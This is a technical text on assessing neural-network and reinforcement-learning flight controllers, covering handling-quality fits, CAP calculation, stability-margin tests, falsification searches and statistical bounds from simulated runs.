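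The engineer checks that the gain and phase errors stay within the bounds at every frequency, because the total error can be low even when the error at one frequency is large. If any error is out of bounds, the team should report a failed fit.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues illustrated why this check matters by simulating an F-15 with a neural network that adapts after damage. The model fitted to the undamaged aircraft had a damping ratio of 1.1, a natural frequency of 2.9 radians per second and a delay of 0.005 seconds. After damage and adaptation, the values were 0.63, 2.02 and 0.026. All six numbers are within common Level 1 limits, but the fitted model matched the damaged aircraft noticeably less well. They concluded that higher-order effects were significant, which the fitted numbers alone would not reveal.

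A pitch-rate fit can also give a value for the time constant T that no real aircraft would have, because changes in the other parameters can compensate for the error in T. Engineers call this the galloping time constant. Fixing T prevents it but can worsen the fit. Jansen's review favors fitting the load-factor response at the same time, which ties T to a second measurement. The choice of method affects CAP directly, because doubling T while the frequency stays the same doubles the calculated CAP.

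### Calculating CAP

At constant speed, the steady pitch rate determines the change in load factor, so an engineer can calculate CAP from the pitch response and the speed:

CAP = q̇₀ / n = q̇₀ / (V q_ss / g)

Here q̇₀ is the initial pitch acceleration after a step command, n is the steady change in load factor, V is the speed, q_ss is the steady pitch rate and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

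Suppose the aircraft flies at 90 metres per second and settles at a pitch rate of 2 degrees per second, or 0.035 radians per second. The load factor changes by 90 × 0.035 / 9.81, or about 0.32 g. If the initial pitch acceleration is 10 degrees per second squared, or 0.175 radians per second squared, CAP is about 0.54, which is inside the Level 1 band of 0.28 to 3.42 that Jansen uses. The acceleration must be in radians, because the same calculation in degrees gives 31.

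The same pitch response would give a lower CAP at a higher speed, because a given pitch rate produces more load factor there. CAP would be 0.35 at 140 metres per second and would fall below the Level 1 minimum above about 175, so a good result at one speed is weak evidence of good handling in the rest of the envelope.

CAP can also come from the fitted model:

CAP = (ω² T g / V) × (peak acceleration of the aircraft / initial acceleration of the fitted model)

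The second factor corrects for the time a real elevator takes to move. In the fitted model, pitch acceleration jumps to its highest value as soon as the delay ends, but the aircraft's acceleration peaks later and lower because of the elevator. If the fit in the example gives ω = 3.54 radians per second and T = 0.5 seconds, the first factor is 0.68. The model's initial acceleration is 12.5 degrees per second squared and the aircraft's peak is 10, so the correction is 0.8 and CAP is again about 0.54.

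Calculating CAP both ways is a useful check, and Jansen did so in the preliminary experiments. If the two values differ, the fit may be poor, or the step may have been large enough to take the controller out of its linear range.

### Comparing with the limits and repeating the test

Jansen lists these limits for the Citation from MIL-STD-1797A, an earlier edition of the military standard:

| Parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
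|---|---|---|---|
| Short-period damping ratio | 0.35 to 1.3 | 0.25 to 2.0 | At least 0.15 |
| Short-period frequency (rad/s) | At least 1.0 | At least 0.6 | No limit |
| Time delay (s) | Below 0.10 | Below 0.20 | Below 0.25 |
| CAP (per g per s²) | 0.28 to 3.42 | 0.15 to 9.85 | No limit |

CAP and damping both have to be in Level 1 for a Level 1 result. The assessor also has to state the flight phase, since the standard has separate categories for phases that need rapid manoeuvring or precise tracking, for gentler phases such as cruise, and for take-off and landing.

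The team then repeats the measurements at other speeds, altitudes, masses and centres of gravity. At each condition it needs several runs with commands of different sizes. If the loop is linear, these runs should all give the same gain and phase curves. The report should state the largest command for which the fits still agree, because the measurements don't support the calculated Level for larger commands.

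### The reinforcement-learned controller for the Citation

Jansen trained two versions of the pitch-rate network. Jansen rewarded the plain version only for accurate tracking. It moved the elevator aggressively, so Jansen also penalized the second version, called the "smoothed network" here, whenever it responded differently to nearly identical readings.

Each training run consisted of 200 simulated 30-second flights at 2,000 metres and 90 metres per second, with random step commands of up to 2 degrees per second. Training used a linear aircraft model without elevator limits. Jansen then tested the finished networks on a nonlinear model with those limits, using a 3-2-1-1 signal of up to 1 degree per second.

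A training run counted as successful if the average tracking error was at most 5 per cent and the average elevator speed at most 0.5 degrees per second. In 76 training runs, the plain network succeeded 26 per cent of the time and the smoothed network 53 per cent. These rates depend heavily on the thresholds. With an elevator threshold of 1 degree per second, the plain network's rate rises to 75 per cent. With an error threshold of 10 per cent instead, the smoothed network's rate rises to 79 per cent. The plain networks therefore failed mainly because they moved the elevator too fast, and the smoothed ones mainly because their tracking error was too large.

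Jansen plotted one successful run of each version. The tracking error was 0.95 per cent for the plain network and 3.53 per cent for the smoothed one, compared with 1.27 per cent for Jansen's high-gain linear controller and 7.69 per cent for the low-gain one. Successful plain networks averaged 1.26 per cent, practically the same as the high-gain controller, so the plotted run's lower error does not show that plain networks generally track better.

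To assess handling qualities, Jansen linearised each controller, combined it with the reference model and the linear aircraft model, and fitted the equivalent system from 0.1 to 10 radians per second. The tests covered four combinations of speed and altitude, plus shifts of the centre of gravity by 0.25 metres forward and aft. Jansen reports Level 1 for all four controllers in every condition, and Jansen and Kampen repeat the Level 1 claim for the learned controller in their conference paper. The other measurements differ much more:

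| Controller | Error at the training condition | Error at the five other conditions | Error with sensor noise | Average elevator speed without and with noise (deg/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.26% | 9.5 to 16.8% | 10.75% | 0.44 and 6.87 |
| Smoothed network | 3.61% | 4.3 to 5.5% | 8.36% | 0.38 and 0.44 |
| High-gain linear | 1.27% | 0.9 to 1.7% | 1.79% | 0.45 and 4.27 |
| Low-gain linear | 7.69% | 5.7 to 9.4% | 9.30% | 0.12 and 0.45 |

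The network figures are averages over successful training runs. The noise tests took place at the training condition.

### How much the Level 1 result proves

The result shows that an engineer can apply the standard criteria to a neural network and get meaningful numbers. It is much weaker evidence that these networks fly well. At 5,000 metres and 140 metres per second, the plain networks had an average error of 16.8 per cent and the high-gain linear controller had less than 1 per cent, yet both count as Level 1.

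The width of the band is part of the explanation, since its upper CAP limit is 12 times the lower one. Much of the result also comes from the reference model, because Jansen chose its frequency and damping to satisfy Level 1. A controller that follows the model even roughly will have most of its handling qualities. The Level 1 result therefore applies to the whole system, and the test team would have to start testing again if someone removed or changed the reference model.

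Missing data also make the results look better, because the handling-quality plots include only successful fits from successful training runs. Jansen acknowledges that the plots therefore don't show the plain network's poor tracking away from the training condition. An assessor should count each failed fit as a condition where the applicant has not demonstrated Level 1.

The failed training runs matter less than they may seem to, because an authority would certify one frozen network, not the training method. The plain network that Jansen selected for plotting had an error of 1.7 per cent at 5,000 metres and 140 metres per second, a tenth of the average for its type. But the successful networks were selected using the same 3-2-1-1 test that supplied their scores at the training condition, so those scores probably overstate their performance somewhat. An assessor should ask how many networks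 the applicant trained and should test the chosen one with commands that were not used to select it.

The linearised fit's most serious omission is the lag caused by the elevator's speed limit. In every condition for which Jansen plotted the plain network, the network drove the elevator to its maximum speed of 20 degrees per second, even though the commands never exceeded 1 degree per second.

The lag can be large. If the linear model requires the elevator to swing 4 degrees each way at 10 radians per second, the elevator's peak speed must be 40 degrees per second. An elevator limited to 20 degrees per second would move back and forth at that constant speed, about 38 degrees of phase behind the intended motion. At this frequency, that lag equals an extra delay of about 0.07 seconds, or two-thirds of the Level 1 allowance. The linearised fit would not include this extra delay, but a frequency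 sweep with commands of realistic size would reveal it, and so would the elevator recording.

Jansen's handling-quality results also assume perfect sensors. In a separate test, Jansen added noise and a constant bias to the pitch-rate and acceleration measurements. The plain network's average elevator speed rose to 6.87 degrees per second, a third of the maximum, and Jansen judged both it and the high-gain linear controller impractical because of the wear on the elevator. The smoothed network moved the elevator only slightly more than before, but its error rose to 8.36 per cent, above Jansen's threshold for success. The thesis gives errors and elevator speeds for this test but no new handling-quality Levels.

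The smoothed network tracked better than the low-gain linear controller, but the high-gain one tracked better than the network in all six conditions and with noise. Jansen's conclusion that the network tracks better than the linear controllers is therefore too favourable to it. The high-gain controller's weakness was the elevator activity that noise caused. Jansen tuned the two linear controllers by hand to show opposite extremes, so a gain between them might match the smoothed network. Anyone who wants to justify the network should test this first.

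No pilot flew any of the four controllers, even in a simulator, so the Levels remain untested predictions. Jansen describes a NASA study with stronger evidence for another nonlinear controller, which calculates its commands by inverting a model of the aircraft. The researchers fitted equivalent systems to flight data from an F/A-18, checked the fits against the mismatch bounds, and compared the results with the pilots' comments. The same test on the Citation would show whether the linearised predictions hold. Jansen chose this aircraft partly because Delft operates one for research. Jansen also leaves stability margins, which require separate gain and delay tests, for future work.

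### Later studies and the cost of smoothing

Other recent controllers also move the controls abruptly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026), the controller stops the aircraft's rotation, but the control surfaces chatter, or move rapidly back and forth. The researchers attribute this to a reward that doesn't penalise fast changes in the commands. *Improving Action Smoothness of a Cascaded Online Learning Flight Control System* (2025) combines such a penalty with a low-pass filter, which removes fast movements from the command.

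Smoothing can harm handling qualities. Jansen tried penalising changes from one time step to the next but abandoned this because the aircraft became sluggish. A filter has a similar drawback. For example, a second-order filter with a natural frequency of 20 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.7 delays slow elevator commands by about 0.07 seconds. How much of this delay reaches the pilot depends on the rest of the loop, so the test team has to repeat the whole measurement after adding or changing a filter.

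Andrianantara and colleagues applied the method to a wider range of test conditions, identifying the short-period parameters of their adaptive Citation X controller at 64 simulated cruise conditions. They found Level 1 handling qualities in all of them, though the minimum CAP they required for cruise was 0.085, less than a third of Jansen's minimum. They say that a complete assessment of handling qualities still needs pilots.

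Neumark (2025) wrote a thesis at Delft on moving a controller trained by Jansen's method from simulation to reality, this time with recurrent networks. A recurrent network's output depends on stored values as well as sensor readings, so a linear model around trim is incomplete unless it includes both. The stored values can't be observed in a flight test, but the team can repeat the same sweep after different manoeuvres and check whether the fitted parameters change.

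## Measuring stability margins on the running loop

The fitted models in the previous section describe the loop as it was during the test, but they do not show how close it is to a sustained oscillation. An assessor can measure this margin by changing the loop in small steps until it becomes unstable, without examining the controller's internals.

### What a margin protects against

No aircraft matches its model exactly. The elevator may be more powerful than the wind-tunnel data suggested, which raises the loop's gain, or a new flight computer may take longer to compute each step, which adds delay. A stability margin is the largest error of one kind that the loop can have and remain stable.

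The upper and lower gain margins are the factors by which the gain can rise or fall before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra phase lag the loop tolerates at its crossover frequency, where a signal travels round the loop and returns with its original amplitude. The delay margin is the phase margin, in radians, divided by the crossover frequency.

Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, analyze a loop that becomes unstable at 3.6 times its normal gain or with 29.1 degrees of extra lag. At the loop's crossover frequency of 1.78 radians per second, that lag corresponds to a delay margin of 0.29 seconds. They warn that the usual requirement of a 6-decibel gain margin and a 45-degree phase margin is enough only if the model is fairly accurate at the frequencies where the loop would become unstable. A learned controller that reacts very quickly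 may push those frequencies into a range where engineers know the airframe less well.

### Raising the gain or delay until the loop oscillates

The test team inserts a small program between the controller and the actuator that multiplies the command by an adjustable factor or delays it by an adjustable time. The factor should apply only to the command's deviation from the trimmed elevator angle. If trim needs 3 degrees of elevator, doubling the whole command would move the elevator to 6 degrees and push the aircraft into a different flight condition.

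The team starts from steady flight, disturbs the aircraft with a small doublet and records whether the motion dies away. If it does, the team raises the gain or delay and repeats the run. Once the team has found one value at which the motion dies away and one at which it doesn't, it can bisect the range between them by testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the limit. Starting from a range of 0 to 0.5 seconds, six runs locate the delay margin to within 0.008 seconds. The team finds the lower gain margin in the same way, by reducing the gain.

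Bisection is reliable only if the loop is stable at every delay below the limit and unstable at every delay above it. This is usually true, but a lightly damped structural vibration can become unstable at one delay and stable again at a longer one, so a coarse sweep of the whole range should come before bisection.

The team also needs a rule for what counts as unstable. When the elevator reaches its speed limit, an oscillation may stop growing and continue at a constant size, and that should still count as a failure. *Control of Flight* sets a stricter rule for nonlinear systems, under which the margin ends as soon as the loop loses either stability or its ability to track commands.

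The team should search for the limit in a simulator or on a ground rig with the real flight computer. In flight, they can instead check only that the loop has the required margin. For example, they can double the gain and confirm that a small disturbance still dies away, with a switch ready to restore the normal gain at once.

### Computing the margins from an injected signal

The other method never takes the loop near instability. The team adds a small test signal d to the controller's command u, so that the actuator receives v = u + d. It records all three signals and calculates the loop's frequency response:

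L(ω) = −S_du / S_dv

where S_du and S_dv are the cross-spectra of the test signal with u and with v. Dividing u by v directly would be simpler, but turbulence affects both of them and would bias the result. Where L has a phase of −180 degrees, the upper gain margin is 1/|L|. Where |L| is 1, the phase margin is the distance of the phase from −180 degrees.

The multisine, a sum of sine waves at chosen frequencies, is a convenient test signal. *Comparison of Multisine Peak Factor Minimization Algorithms for Aircraft System Identification* (2026) examines ways of choosing the waves' phases to keep the signal's peaks low, which keeps the aircraft's response small. Engineers can apply multisines to several control surfaces at once and still separate their effects if each surface has its own set of frequencies.

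Choosing the amplitude takes care. In *System Identification of an Octocopter in Hover using Full-Harmonic Orthogonal Multisine Inputs* (2026), testers at NASA's Langley Research Center began with small, short manoeuvres and increased them until the response was large enough to use. They chose a signal with a period of 18.9 seconds and an amplitude of 12 per cent of the maximum throttle command. They were modelling the vehicle, but the same gradual approach suits a margin test.

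For a nonlinear controller, the calculated curve holds only near the amplitude and flight condition of the test. *State-Compensation-Linearization-Based Stability Margin Analysis for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) tries to overcome this limit by combining frequency-sweep data with a stability condition for the whole nonlinear system. The method works only for systems of a certain form, and an assessor cannot confirm that a system has this form when its controller is sealed.

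### Where to break the loop

Engineers say they "break the loop" at the point where they insert the gain, delay or test signal. An aircraft with several control surfaces has several such points, and engineers normally test one actuator at a time.

Tests at the actuators can miss the effect of part of the controller. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) analyses a controller with an added observer, which estimates disturbances from sensor readings. The observer does not change the margins at the actuators, so tests there cannot detect its effect. The team should therefore repeat the tests at each sensor.

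In a linear loop with one sensor and one surface, the margins are the same whether they are measured at the sensor or at the controller's output. With a neural network they may differ, because doubling a sensor reading can immediately switch hidden units on or off, while doubling the network's output directly changes only the command sent to the surface.

Testing one loop at a time can also miss errors that occur together. Seiler and colleagues give the example of a simplified spinning satellite with two control inputs. When either loop is tested alone, the phase margin is 90 degrees and no increase in gain causes instability. Yet the satellite becomes unstable if one input is 10 per cent weaker than expected and the other 10 per cent stronger. On an aircraft, the team should vary the gains of related surfaces, such as the ailerons and rudder, in opposite directions as well as together.

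### Results for learned controllers

Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, applied the insertion method to an autopilot for an airframe that flies at Mach 2 to 4. Linear theory is hard to apply to a neural network, so they defined the margins by how much gain or delay they could insert in front of the actuator before the loop became unstable. The gain margin was 20 log₁₀ k decibels, where k is the largest gain that kept the loop stable. For the phase margin, they increased the delay Δt to its limit, measured the frequency f of the resulting oscillation in hertz, and calculated 360 f Δt degrees. In simulations at 6, 8 and 10 kilometres, the gain margin exceeded 6 decibels and the phase margin exceeded 45 degrees.

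This is good evidence that the method works but weaker evidence about neural networks in general. The network sets four gains in a conventional autopilot rather than moving the fins directly, so the loop keeps a structure that engineers understand well. The airframe is unstable by itself, so the loop also needs a lower gain margin, which is how far the gain can fall before the loop becomes unstable, but Shin and colleagues tested only gain increases. Their actuator model has no limits on fin angle or speed.

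Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, estimated stability margins from experiments, without a model. Their learned controller had only four gains and balanced a pendulum upright by moving a motor-driven arm. To test a delay, they delayed the sensor readings, started the pendulum near upright and ran it for five seconds, repeating this five times. The delay passed if the arm stayed within 8 degrees and the pendulum within 4 degrees throughout the last second of every run. Bisection finds the largest passing delay among m candidates in about log₂ m tests. Longer runs showed that some controllers had passed wrongly, and the method has no formal guarantee on its error.

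They then used the margins as training goals in simulation and tried the resulting controllers on the real pendulum, with 25 runs for each figure below:

| Training goal | Failures on the standard pendulum | Failures with 2 grams added |
|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 80% | 100% |
| Performance and delay margin | 32% | 84% |
| Performance and lower gain margin | 0% | 0% |

A better delay margin in simulation gave little protection against extra mass. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the gain margin did better partly because its estimates were less noisy. An assessor shouldn't accept one kind of margin as a substitute for another.

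Agyei and colleagues measured both margins for their classical controller and their four learned ones, all with the same performance objective:

| System | Gain margin, classical (dB) | Gain margin, learned (dB) | Delay margin, classical (s) | Delay margin, learned (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 40.00 | 1.83 to 2.51 | 1.70 | 0.70 to 1.61 |
| Two masses joined by a spring | 21.15 | 1.43 to 2.85 | 0.17 | 0.25 to 0.52 |
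| Underwater vehicle | 25.30 | 13.32 to 16.45 | 0.69 | 0.32 to 0.42 |
| Underwater vehicle, severe test | Unstable | 2.80 to 7.55 | Unstable | 0.11 to 0.37 |

On the first two systems, every learned controller has a gain margin far below the 6 decibels that aircraft standards normally require. On the two-mass system, a gain increase of 18 to 39 per cent is enough to destabilise them. All four learned controllers still tolerate more delay there than the classical controller, which has a much larger gain margin. None of these systems is an aircraft, and Agyei and colleagues list no margins for the small quadrotor they also flew, so the values themselves don't carry over to flight control.

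The severe test combined a larger heading command with limits on the rudder's angle and speed, dynamics missing from the model, a disturbance and sensor noise. The margins of three of the four learned controllers fell below 6 decibels. The classical controller had the largest margins in the ordinary test but was the only one to lose stability in the severe one. Its integrator kept accumulating error while the rudder was at its limit. Because these conditions all changed at once, the test does not isolate the effect of the larger command.

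### How the margin changes away from trim

A simple loop shows the effect of the operating point by itself. Suppose that a controller corrects a pitch error by commanding a pitch rate k times as large, and that the aircraft follows immediately. The loop then behaves as k/s. Its gain at frequency ω is k/ω, so the crossover frequency is k. Its lag is 90 degrees at every frequency, which leaves a phase margin of 90 degrees, or π/2 radians. The delay margin is therefore

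τ = π / (2k)

Now suppose a network replaces the constant k. Near zero error, its slope is 5 per second, so one degree of error produces a correction of 5 degrees per second. Beyond one degree of error, the slope is 20 per second. A test at trim gives a delay margin of π/10, or 0.314 seconds.

Suppose next that a partly extended flap keeps pushing the nose up at 7 degrees per second. The loop settles at an error of 1.1 degrees, where the network's correction balances this push. The slope of the correction at that error is 20, so the delay margin is π/40, or 0.079 seconds. The margin measured at trim was four times as large, although the controller has not changed.

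The gain margin shrinks too. If the loop already contains a delay of 0.05 seconds, it becomes unstable when the slope reaches 31.4. With that delay, the upper gain margin is 16 decibels at trim but only 3.9 decibels with the flap extended, which would fail a 6-decibel requirement.

The size of the disturbance matters even without a steady push. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a swing of half a degree stays where the slope is 5 and dies away, but a swing of several degrees spends most of its time where the slope is 20 and grows. In many networks, the slope instead falls for large inputs, which helps against delay but can leave an unstable airframe with too little feedback.

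Short runs can produce false passes. In the same loop, with a slope of 5 and a delay just 0.01 seconds beyond the limit, the oscillation takes almost ten seconds to double. A five-second run that only checks whether the motion stays within bounds could easily miss the growth, so the team should compare the heights of successive peaks.

An engineer can check every slope if there are only a few. *Robust Linear Design for Flight Control Systems with Operational Constraints* (2025) does this for a controller whose feedback changes when the aircraft reaches a limit, by calculating margins for every combination of active and inactive limits. A network with 128 hidden units has far too many possible combinations to check. Most never occur in flight, but the assessor of a sealed controller can't tell which ones do, so they have to choose test conditions that are likely to reach the steep regions.

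### Gain and delay changing together

A loop can pass separate tests of gain and delay and still fail when both change slightly at the same time. Seiler and colleagues give an extreme example, a loop whose gain can fall to 0.2 or rise to 2.1 times normal and whose phase margin is 45 degrees. Their transfer function implies a delay margin of about 0.55 seconds.

At 2.34 radians per second, however, a signal returns round this loop with 93 per cent of its original size and a lag of 174 degrees. Raising the gain by 8 per cent restores its full size, and a delay of less than 0.05 seconds adds the 6 degrees of lag needed to complete the half-cycle. Together, these changes make the oscillation sustain itself. Testing either change alone would miss this weakness, because with only the extra delay the signal at this frequency still shrinks on every trip, and with only the extra gain it does not return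 exactly half a cycle late.

Seiler and colleagues explain that hand-designed controllers were usually too simple to have this problem. Automated design over a rich class of controllers can improve both separate margins while making the loop less tolerant of combined changes. Training a neural network is this kind of design, especially if the reward includes one of the separate margins.

An assessor can test combined changes in gain and delay by repeating the delay search at several gains, such as 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.2 and 1.4 times normal, and plotting the boundary between stable and unstable combinations. *Control of Flight* extends the search to two channels, each with its own gain and delay. If the assessor has a linear model of the loop, the disk margin covers combined changes in gain and phase without a search.

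### A test matrix

The assessor has to combine these variations systematically:

| What to vary | Suggested values | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Flight condition | Corners and middle of the speed and altitude range; extreme masses and centres of gravity | High or low airframe gain; conditions missing from the training |
| Size of the disturbance | Just above sensor noise; a normal command; the largest permitted command | Changes of slope; actuator limits |
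| Steady disturbance | None; the largest expected push nose up and nose down | A steep region away from trim |
| Inserted change | More gain; less gain; delay; delay with raised gain | Low separate or joint margins |
| Place of insertion | Each actuator; each sensor | Weaknesses that one place hides |
| Earlier manoeuvre, if the controller has memory | Level flight; a hard turn | Margins that depend on stored values |

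Five flight conditions, three disturbance sizes and three steady disturbances make 45 combinations. Testing four inserted changes in each combination, with six bisection runs per change, takes 1,080 runs for each insertion point. At 20 seconds per run, this is six hours of simulated flight, which a computer can complete much faster. The team can then use injected signals to check a few of the conditions in flight, including those with the lowest margins if they are safe to fly.

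The requirement applies to the lowest margin in the matrix, which an average would hide. The report should give that margin with its flight condition, disturbance size and steady disturbance, so another team can repeat the run. For an adaptive controller, the report must also identify the parameters at the time of the test, because the margins change as the controller learns.

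## Testing in simulation and stating what the tests show

The test matrix for stability margins covers a few dozen conditions that the assessor chose. In service, the aircraft will meet gusts, loadings and modelling errors outside that matrix, and simulation can cover many more of these than flight tests can. Engineers can use a directed search to look for a failure or the worst case, but the search doesn't show how often it would happen. To estimate how often a requirement fails, they need random sampling, which will usually miss the worst case if the sample is of ordinary size.

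### Clearance on a grid

Before the first flight, a manufacturer has to show that the control laws are safe, which military engineers call clearance. *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) describes how European manufacturers do it. Engineers lay a grid over the flight envelope in Mach number, altitude and angle of attack. At each grid point they vary the mass, moments of inertia, centre of gravity, aerodynamic coefficients and air-data errors within their tolerances, and look for the combination that gives the worst result for each criterion. These checks define a region in which the aircraft may fly. Where the aircraft fails a criterion, the engineers investigate further, change the controller or restrict the envelope.

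Their benchmark was a simulated fighter that had to meet four criteria. The loop's frequency response had to stay out of a forbidden zone around instability, and any divergence had to be slow. To guard against pilot-induced oscillation, the pitch response at 180 degrees of lag had to be below about 0.16 degrees per pound of stick force. The angle of attack had to stay below 29 degrees and the load factor below 7 g when the pilot pulled the stick fully back, either over three seconds or almost at once.

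The grid's main weakness is the number of combinations. Even if engineers test only the two extremes of each uncertain quantity, ten quantities give 1,024 combinations at every grid point, and twenty give more than a million. The worst case may also lie between the extremes, especially with a neural network, whose effective gains can change anywhere in the range.

Selier and colleagues asked industry specialists to assess five newer methods. The specialists rated optimisation the most promising, because it can search for the worst case of any criterion that engineers can write as a formula. They also warned that optimisation isn't guaranteed to find the worst case.

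### A three-step clearance

*Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (Weiser, 2025) combines a grid, a search and random sampling. The aircraft is an uncrewed, solar-powered design from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, that spans 27 metres and weighs only 136 kilograms. Its controller is conventional, but nearly all of the process would also work for a learned one.

Engineers first run a grid of simulated commands, gusts and faults at three altitudes and four airspeeds. A program scores every run against the requirements. The whole set takes about two hours on a 16-core processor, so engineers can repeat it after each major change. Between 4 and 5 per cent of the tests failed. Some of these failures were scoring errors, because the program counted a planned intervention by the envelope protection as poor tracking. Others were real failures, in which gusts pushed the aircraft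 past its limits before even full control deflection could stop it.

Weiser also checked that the tests exercised every line and decision in the control software. This check is not very informative for a neural network, which runs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes an alternative called FalsifyAI, which ranks test inputs by a coverage measure that accounts for time and then searches near them for failures.

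The second step is a worst-case search over eleven quantities: six aerodynamic coefficients, each up to 15 per cent off, the centre of gravity, the altitude, the airspeed, and the length and direction of a gust. The search found cases that broke three of the six limits. The load factor reached 2.39 g against a limit of 2 g. The airspeed reached 1.08 times the never-exceed speed, and in another case it fell about 4 per cent below the stall speed.

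In the third step, Weiser ran 3,000 random simulations with the nominal aircraft model and 3,000 with each of the three worst-case sets of modelling errors, varying the altitude, airspeed and gust. None of the 12,000 runs exceeded the worst values from the search, which is good evidence that the search worked. The load factors were distributed almost identically in all four groups, so the modelling errors hardly affected them, even though the search had paired its worst load factor with a particular set of errors. Weiser concluded that retuning the controller was unlikely to help and that the operator should avoid such gusts.

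### How a directed search works

Suppose the load factor must stay below 2 g for 20 seconds after a gust. Engineers can write this requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation that combines conditions with time limits, and a program can then calculate a score called the robustness for each run. For this requirement, the robustness is the smallest value of 2 − n(t) during the 20 seconds, where n(t) is the load factor in g. A run that peaks at 1.6 g scores 0.4 and passes, while one that peaks at 2.39 g scores −0.39 and fails.

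Searching for a run with negative robustness is called falsification. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, set out a common algorithm for it, simulated annealing. Applied to the gust requirement, it works like this:

1. Choose a random gust, airspeed and set of modelling errors, run the simulation and calculate the robustness. If it is negative, stop and report the failure.
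2. Change the conditions slightly and run the simulation again. If the robustness is now negative, stop and report the failure.
3. If the robustness fell, continue from the new conditions. If it rose by Δ, continue from them with probability e^(−Δ/T), and otherwise go back to the old ones.
4. Reduce T, which is called the temperature, and repeat from step 2.
5. After a set number of repeats, start again from new random conditions. Stop when the budget of time or runs is used up.

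The third step lets the search escape from a dead end. The probability of accepting a rise of 0.1 is 61 per cent at a temperature of 0.2 but below 1 per cent at 0.02, so the search ranges widely at first and then settles.

The algorithm needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on a controller whose internals cannot be inspected. When it tests several requirements at once, it tends to keep finding violations of the one that is easiest to violate, so Shi and colleagues aim each search at one requirement. They also speed up the search by replacing the network with a few linear controllers that imitate it. On eight systems with learned controllers, their success rate was 83.5 per cent higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool, for the same number of trials. An assessor who uses such a substitute should repeat every failure with the real network before counting it.

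Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure rather than any failure. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances at each time step and gets a higher reward when a more likely sequence of disturbances ends in failure. According to *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), the simulator needs only four functions: load a state, advance one step, report whether the run has ended, and report whether it has failed.

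Adaptive stress testing has contributed to a certification case. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several kinds of near-collision in simulated encounters when used on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that prevents mid-air collisions. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it on part of a commercial flight management system under development. It found more failures than the methods they compared it with, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

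### A search against a learned flight controller

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller for a 4.9-kilogram uncrewed aircraft. The controller, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, steers the aircraft along a figure-of-eight path in wind. A second network, the adversary, continually altered the aerodynamic coefficients to push the aircraft off the path. The limits on how much and how fast it could change them came from flight data.

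With random changes inside the same limits, the largest distance from the path averaged 6.50 metres over 1,000 simulated flights. With the adversary, it averaged 8.02 metres, 23 per cent more. A conventional controller did worse in both tests, at 9.90 and 12.12 metres.

The learned controller's true worst-case error may be larger still, because the adversary had not learned the network's own weak points. Marquis and colleagues had trained it against a conventional controller so that they could compare the learned controllers fairly. Averages also hide the worst flights. Several of the networks they trained in an earlier comparison had average errors near 9 metres but occasionally strayed up to 25 metres from the path. An assessor should therefore set a limit on the error and count the flights that exceed it.

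### Why a search gives no frequency

A search concentrates on bad conditions, so its failure rate does not measure how often failures occur in ordinary flight. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) reports searches on four simulated vehicles, including an F-16. The experimenters chose the requirements so that between 55 and 90 per cent of searches would find a violation. These percentages therefore describe the requirements and the search algorithm. Even if 90 per cent of searches found a violation, the aircraft could still violate the requirement only once in a million normal flights.

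A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, since a different starting point or more simulations might have found one. Ruling out failure across a whole range of conditions requires a mathematical proof.

### What a number of clean runs supports

To estimate a frequency, the assessor draws the conditions at random from the distribution expected in service and counts the failures. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on p:

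p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

It takes 2,995 simulated runs without a failure to support the claim that a controller fails in at most 1 run in 1,000. If the true failure probability were higher, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in that many runs. The same claim takes about 4,740 runs if there is one failure, and about 6,300 if there are two.

When failures are common, the assessor should report the count with an interval. *Aero-VPA* (2026) does this for a learned drone controller that completed 38 of 180 test missions without help (21.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 15.8 to 27.6). The assessor must also state who was flying. In the same study, the success rate reached 94.0 per cent by the third round of training when a supervisor handed some of the flying to an expert, but no version of the controller exceeded 21.1 per cent alone.

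The 3/n rule has conditions that are easy to break:

- The assessor has to fix the number of runs in advance. Adding runs after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes the bound invalid.
- Each run has to be independent. One simulated hour contains 360,000 steps of a controller that runs 100 times a second, but these steps are not 360,000 separate tests.
- The runs must all use the final controller. A network with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 2,995-run test. If a developer tries 14 such networks, the chance that at least one passes is about 50 per cent.

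The result also depends on how failure is defined. Weiser chose 3,000 runs per group to demonstrate a probability below 1 in 1,000. No run exceeded 2.39 g, so the result supports that figure for load factors above 2.39 g, but not for the 2 g limit, because gusts pushed the load factor past 2 g with every set of modelling errors. Every run included a severe gust, so the probability is per severe gust, not per flight hour.

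### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation usually aims for at most one failure per billion flight hours when the failure would destroy the aircraft. By the 3/n rule, supporting this figure directly would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 342,000 years. In simulation, a thousand processors, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would finish in about four months. But any simulator's modeling error would be much larger than the statistical uncertainty in the result.

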